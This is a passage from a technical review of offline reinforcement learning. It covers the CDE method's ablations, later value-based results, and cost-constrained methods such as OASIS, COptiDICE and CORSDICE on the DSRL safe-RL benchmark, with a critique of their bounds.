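| 3.0 | 30% | 121.7 | 154.2 | 189.7 | 155.2 |
| 0.3 (standard) | 3% | 134.1 | 146.1 | 210.0 | 163.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.3% | 132.7 | 135.2 | 174.5 | 147.5 |
| 0.003 | 0.03% | 114.5 | 89.4 | 51.6 | 85.2 |
| OptiDICE | no explicit limit | 111.0 | 145.2 | 155.7 | 137.3 |

Too tight a limit is clearly harmful. Maps of where the agent spent its time in the large maze show it stuck at starting points and partway along its route. Loosening the limit too far does much less damage. At a ratio of 3.0, CDE's mean is still above OptiDICE's on all three mazes, and it keeps more than two thirds of its average lead. The strict limit may therefore explain only a small part of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't settle this because no run removes the limit entirely.

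Some evidence suggests that training on unseen actions helps. When Cen and colleagues sampled one unseen action per state instead of five, the average score across the mazes fell from 163.4 to 142.4, and the score on maze2d-medium dropped below OptiDICE's. Ten samples gave about the same result as five. On the binary MuJoCo tasks, success rates fell when the share of unseen actions in the reference mixture rose well above the standard 10%.

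Changing the definition of "unseen" made little difference. When Cen and colleagues shrank the seen region to 30% of its standard width, all three maze scores stayed within about three points of the originals. They did not try a wider region, which would have better tested whether the standard definition restricts too many plausible actions.

Training the values before the policy seems to contribute little. CDE scored 134.1, 146.1 and 210.0 with this warm-up and 136.2, 141.7 and 205.4 without it, differences well within the spread between seeds. A likely reason is that CDE's value step never uses the policy, so an early policy cannot corrupt the values.

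CDE's gains may also come from training its policy only on states from successful trajectories. An obvious control is to clone only those trajectories, without using values or ratios, but none of the seven baselines does this. The corl-team's results do include a similar method, which clones the best 10% of trajectories. The comparison on the six main binary MuJoCo tasks omits even plain cloning. Filtering is especially easy on those tasks because the reward label already identifies the top quarter of the data. Without a control that clones only successful trajectories, it is impossible to tell how much of CDE's success there comes from its optimisation.

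Filtered cloning probably would not explain the maze results. The point mass has momentum, so it must brake to stay at the goal after reaching it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that in maze2d-large, when the point was inside the goal region but moving away from its centre, only 28.64% of the recorded actions opposed the motion. A policy cloned from those actions would often drift out of the goal, even if every recorded trajectory had reached it. CDE and OptiDICE have an advantage because they can give more weight to the minority of braking actions.

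### Later results

No independent rerun of CDE seems to have appeared by December 2026, so all of its scores come from the team that developed it. The scores date from 2024 and compare CDE with baselines from 2021 or earlier.

More recently, Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the offline data for the same mazes and the simulator's source code. The agent wrote control programs without trying them in the environment. They scored 154.0, 157.5 and 219.2 on the umaze, medium and large mazes, above CDE's means on all three. The agent had an advantage, though, because it could read the rules of movement and reward in the code, which CDE never sees. It did worse on tasks that needed precise control, averaging 59.9 on nine dense-reward MuJoCo tasks, compared with 80.6 for CQL.

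Value-based methods have also changed in a way that bears on the argument for CDE. Multi-step methods shorten the chain of Bellman updates by adding up n recorded rewards before relying on an estimate:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₜ₊ₙ, a′).

With n = 10, information about a reward 200 steps ahead passes through about 20 estimates instead of 200. However, the recorded rewards reflect the behaviour policy's choices, and their sum varies more when the data mix good and bad behaviour.

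In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) combine returns of many lengths with CQL's penalty. They report consistent, significant gains over single-step methods on D4RL. Kang and Kwon address the variance problem by learning the whole distribution of returns and choosing actions with high, consistent returns. They report outperforming strong baselines across more than 40 tasks, with the largest gains on long tasks and high-variance data. All of CDE's value-based baselines were single-step methods, so its wins over them do not show that it would beat these newer methods.

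Work on small datasets has also continued. *Sparse-Reg* (2025) modifies standard offline algorithms with a penalty that favours sparse networks and tests them on 5,000 to 100,000 samples. It reports improvements in almost all tests on expert data, which suggests that ordinary overfitting, as well as unseen actions, causes some failures on small datasets. Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, instead add information by asking an expert whether the recorded action or the policy's action is better. The "expert" in their experiments is the value function of a stronger policy that had some online training, so the results do not yet show how well the method works with human answers.

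## How the method relates to the lab's work on safety constraints

The Safe AI Lab also works on offline safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy must keep a recorded cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. CDE does not address this problem. Its formulation has rewards but no costs, and it is conservative only about actions absent from the data.

CDE limits actions that are missing from the data, which are not necessarily the unsafe ones. Suppose that in a set of driving logs, drivers on one stretch of road went at 100 km/h on 90% of trips and at 60 km/h on the rest. Driving fast earns more reward but often leads to a near miss. Both speeds are in the data, so CDE's limit applies to neither. Driving fast has the larger advantage, so CDE gives it the larger ratio, and the policy will tend to drive fast even more often than the recorded drivers did. The result is worse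 if nobody in the logs drove at 60 km/h. That speed is then an unseen action, and a policy that visits the road as often as it appears in the data may choose it on at most 3% of visits.

Caution about unseen actions still matters for safety, because the data contain no evidence of what those actions cost. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that policies often handle unfamiliar states and actions badly, and then either break the safety limit or become too conservative. A policy for a dangerous setting therefore needs limits on both cost and unfamiliar actions. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) both treat these as separate constraints, one on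 expected cost and one on distance from the behaviour policy.

### The constrained problem and its benchmark

In a constrained Markov decision process, every step has a cost c(s,a) ≥ 0 as well as a reward. The goal is to maximise expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit κ. If costs are discounted like rewards, the constraint is

Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ) κ.

If each dangerous step has a cost of 1, with γ = 0.99 and κ = 10, the policy may spend at most 10% of its discounted time on dangerous steps. CDE's limit has a similar form, but it applies to time spent on unseen actions, even harmless ones.

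The cost constraint applies to the average over episodes, so a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 200 in the tenth meets a limit of 20.

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used set of tests for this problem. Four of the 11 researchers (Liu, Yao, Cen and Zhao) also co-wrote the CDE paper. The team trained expert policies under different cost limits, recorded the policies' behaviour, and thinned out trajectories with similar total reward and cost. The resulting DSRL datasets contain over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks, 29 involving robots and nine involving driving. A companion library, OSRL, implements existing algorithms for comparison. The benchmark divides each policy's cost by the limit, so a score above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit.

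The driving tasks test the effect of staying close to the data. Cloning the whole dataset gave an average cost of 2.06, about twice the limit. Cloning only the trajectories that met the limit lowered the cost to 0.58, but it also lowered the reward from 0.42 to 0.18.

Cloning safe trajectories met the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks. COptiDICE, a version of OptiDICE with a cost constraint, met it on only eight. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors in value estimates rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning, but an algorithm that underestimates cost may apply almost no safety penalty. They also found that most algorithms had lower costs when trained on more data, so the sparse data CDE is meant for is a safety problem too. They did not test CDE. They tuned the algorithms by trying policies in the simulator, which a real offline user could not do, so the scores may be optimistic.

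### Generating safer data

Liu and colleagues also made "tempting" datasets by removing high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the data. In the remaining data, high reward appears to require high cost. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) addresses this problem.

Many offline methods keep the policy close to the behaviour policy. Yao and colleagues use the term "safe dataset mismatch" for the harm this does when the recorded behaviour differs from the best safe behaviour. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. Such a policy must break the limit, so staying close to its data leads to violations. A conservative policy has less reward and less cost than the optimum, and staying close to its data sacrifices reward.

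They first tried giving more weight to recorded trajectories with a good balance of reward and cost. This worked when the data covered the full range of behaviour, but not with tempting data, because the necessary trajectories were missing. DICE methods have the same problem when they reweight data that lack an action.

OASIS therefore generates new data with a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step to create short sequences of states that match a requested reward and cost. One network infers the action between each pair of states, and others estimate the rewards and costs. Finally, BCQ-Lag, a version of BCQ with an adjustable penalty on cost, learns a policy from the generated data.

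The main test used tempting datasets for six robot tasks, with a cost limit of 20 per episode. The table compares OASIS with BCQ-Lag trained on the original data. Costs are again relative to the limit.

| Task | OASIS reward | OASIS cost | BCQ-Lag reward | BCQ-Lag cost | Best reward of any other safe method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.17 |
| CarRun | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 2.31 | 0.96 |
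| DroneRun | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 5.19 | none was safe |
| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| CarCircle | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.64 |
| DroneCircle | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.49 |

OASIS was the only one of nine methods to stay within the cost limit on all six tasks, and it had the highest reward of any safe method on five. On the ball and car circle tasks, it greatly reduced cost while losing very little reward. On DroneRun, it lost most of the reward.

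If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the three training runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit on CarCircle (0.89 ± 0.59) and at least one on DroneRun (0.79 ± 0.54), even though both averages are below it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding violations entirely remains hard with imperfect demonstrations.

The OASIS paper also reports that the method can learn a good policy from less than 2% of the usual amount of training data. This test differs from CDE's tests on small subsets because it reduces the generated data, not the recorded trajectories that the diffusion model learns from.

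### One bound for reward and cost

OASIS's theory draws on the CDE paper, whose Theorem 2 is the earlier bound on lost return, but OASIS does not use CDE's limit on unseen actions. More data of the same kind cannot shrink the bound's first term, 2R/(1 − γ) × TV, where R is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor and TV is the distance between the data's states and the optimal policy's. If R = 1, γ = 0.99 and TV = 0.1, this term is 2 × 100 × 0.1 = 20, compared with a highest possible return of 100.

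Yao and colleagues give the equivalent bound for cost:

difference in cost ≤ 2C/(1 − γ) × (TV + average difference in actions).

C is the largest cost per step. The second term in the brackets is the total variation distance between the learned and optimal policies' action probabilities, averaged over the optimal policy's states. They credit the bound to a result on imitation learning and to "Lemma 2 in [93]", where [93] is the CDE paper.

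With the same numbers, the first term is again 20. Losing 20 points of reward may be tolerable, but if the cost limit is 10 and the optimal policy reaches it, the bound allows the learned policy a cost of 30, even if it acts perfectly in the optimal policy's states. Changing the distribution of the data can reduce this term, which is why OASIS generates new data. However, its guarantee assumes that, for some requested reward and cost, the diffusion model produces states close to those of the optimal policy, and this assumption is the main thing in doubt when the data is tempting.

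Both bounds rest on Assumption 4 of the CDE paper, that the learned policy's states are at least as close to the optimal ones as the data's are. Cen and colleagues argue that this generally holds because a learned policy usually performs better than the behaviour policy and worse than the optimal one. But performance does not determine which states a policy visits. With perfect expert data, the TV distance between the data's states and the optimal ones is zero, so the assumption requires the learned policy to visit exactly the same states as the expert, which rules out the compounding mistakes that make imitation difficult. The OASIS results give another reason for doubt. On DroneRun, BCQ-Lag had a cost of 5.19 and plain cloning 3.48, so training with a cost penalty seems to have moved the policy further from safe behaviour.

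The proof of Lemma 2 also has a smaller flaw. The lemma averages the difference between learned and optimal actions over the data's states, but the last line of the proof averages it over the optimal policy's states. The training samples come from the data's states, so only the error on those states is sure to shrink. Switching between the two averages can add another TV distance to the bound, which would double the first term.

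Theorem 2 still holds as printed if rewards are never negative and Assumption 4 is true. Without negative rewards, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, because moving 10% of a policy's time from a reward of 1 to a reward of 0 lowers its average reward by 0.1, not 0.2. Removing the factor offsets the extra TV.

### Adding a cost to a DICE method

DICE methods suit constrained problems because the same ratios can estimate both reward and cost. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, added the cost constraint to OptiDICE's optimisation problem and gave it a single price λ. The advantage becomes

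r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γν(s′) − ν(s),

so the algorithm in effect replaces the reward r with r − λc. It raises λ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Suppose that in the driving example, fast driving has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while slow driving has a reward of 0.6 and no cost. At λ = 0.3, fast driving is still better, by 0.7 to 0.6. At λ = 0.5, slow driving is better, by 0.6 to 0.5.

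The estimated cost is the average of w × c over the data. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues point out that a reward estimate can be wrong and still useful if it ranks actions correctly, whereas the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. In the earlier example of an action that is rare in the data, the reweighted estimate was usually zero, so if that action had a cost instead of a reward, the policy would usually look safe.

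COptiDICE therefore constrains a deliberately high estimate of cost. It gives more weight to the more costly recorded transitions, keeps the reweighted data within a set distance of the original, and uses the highest cost this allows. This helps when the data contain too few costly transitions, but not when they contain none, because the estimate is then zero whatever the weights.

### Better policies, worse cost estimates

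More recent DICE methods perform better with a "semi-gradient", which leaves out part of the derivative during training. Kim and colleagues showed that this change makes the ratios unsuitable for estimating cost.

The semi-gradient version treats ν(s′) as fixed, which removes the inflow term that makes OptiDICE's ratios satisfy the flow constraint. It also replaces the starting states with all states in the data. At the minimum, reweighting the data therefore leaves the time spent in each state unchanged. The ratios still show how much more often the policy should take an action in a given state, but not how often it reaches that state.

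For example, suppose recorded drivers spent 1% of their time on an icy road, where every step has a cost of 1. If the learned policy spends half its time on that road, its true average cost is 0.5, but the semi-gradient ratios give an estimate of 0.01.

The same property helps with policy learning. Semi-gradient ratios average 1 in every state, so the policy is trained on every recorded state, whereas OptiDICE's ratios can leave some out.

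Kim and colleagues proposed CORSDICE to get both benefits. It learns a policy with the semi-gradient method using r − λc, then solves a second optimisation problem to find how often that policy visits each state. Multiplying the two sets of ratios gives a usable cost estimate for adjusting λ. In tests that estimated returns on three simulated robots, the extra step cut the typical error from 90.6 to 20.7 on hopper, 87.6 to 26.4 on halfcheetah and 111.6 to 9.2 on walker2d.

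They then tested CORSDICE on the 38 DSRL tasks. The table gives average reward, followed by average cost relative to the limit.

| Task group | Cloning safe trajectories | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium robots (21 tasks) | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.40 / 0.71 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym robots (8) | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.54 / 0.77 |
| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 0.62 / 0.85 |

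CORSDICE kept its average cost within the limit on all 38 tasks, and Kim and colleagues report that it beat the baselines on 27. Cloning safe trajectories met the limit on 30 tasks, and its average cost in each of the three task groups was also within the limit. CORSDICE earned clearly more reward than this simple method in driving, but only 0.05 more in each group of robot tasks. Its average cost was also between 0.9 and 1 on many tasks, so close to the limit that a substantial share of individual episodes probably exceeded it.

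### What a cost limit would mean for CDE

No cost-constrained version of CDE seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest method may be *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses clustering to add conservatism where data are sparse. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises cost estimates and lowers reward estimates for both unsafe and unseen state-action pairs. Both methods adjust estimates, whereas CDE directly limits how much time a policy spends on unseen state-action pairs.

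The formulations suggest a way to combine CDE with a cost constraint, though nobody seems to have tested it. The combined method would add the constraint to CDE's optimization problem, replace r with r − λc in the advantage, and keep the cap on unseen actions. CDE's value step keeps the full derivative, so in principle its ratios can be used to estimate cost.

CDE's limit would then also bound the direct cost of unseen actions. If the largest cost is 1 per step and γ = 0.99, taking such actions 3% of the time adds at most 0.03 × 100 = 3 to the discounted cost. A designer with a cost limit of 10 could reserve 3 for unseen actions and require the recorded actions to stay within the remaining 7.

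This allowance would not cover what happens after an unseen action. In the earlier example, such actions led the policy to spend 49.5% of its time in unrecorded states, where the cost could reach 49.5. Also, the bound applies to the ideal distribution, which CDE's final policy may not match.

The two limits could also conflict. Cen and colleagues show that their constraints are compatible by noting that the behaviour policy satisfies all of them. That argument would fail with dangerous driving logs, because the behaviour policy would break the cost limit. If every recorded action on a road is dangerous and the policy must almost always take recorded actions, there may be no policy that satisfies both.

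CDE's last step would also need to change, because it relies on successful trajectories, and in these logs those could be trips by drivers who arrived by speeding. Selecting trajectories by cost as well would remove those trips but could leave very little data. *DexDICE* (2026) suggests that a small safe set can still be useful. Its imitation method learns from ten high-reward trajectories, ten safe ones and the rest of the data, for which it uses no reward or cost labels. It met the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of DSRL.

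Costs can also be as sparse as the rewards CDE is meant for. For example, the only signal may be that a person stopped the robot. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads such a signal over the steps of a trajectory without changing its total, so the learner gets cost information at every step. It then uses BCQ-Lag, which uses imitation to handle unseen actions and an adjustable penalty to handle cost. A cost-constrained CDE could use these per-step costs too, but it would still need some safe behaviour in the data.
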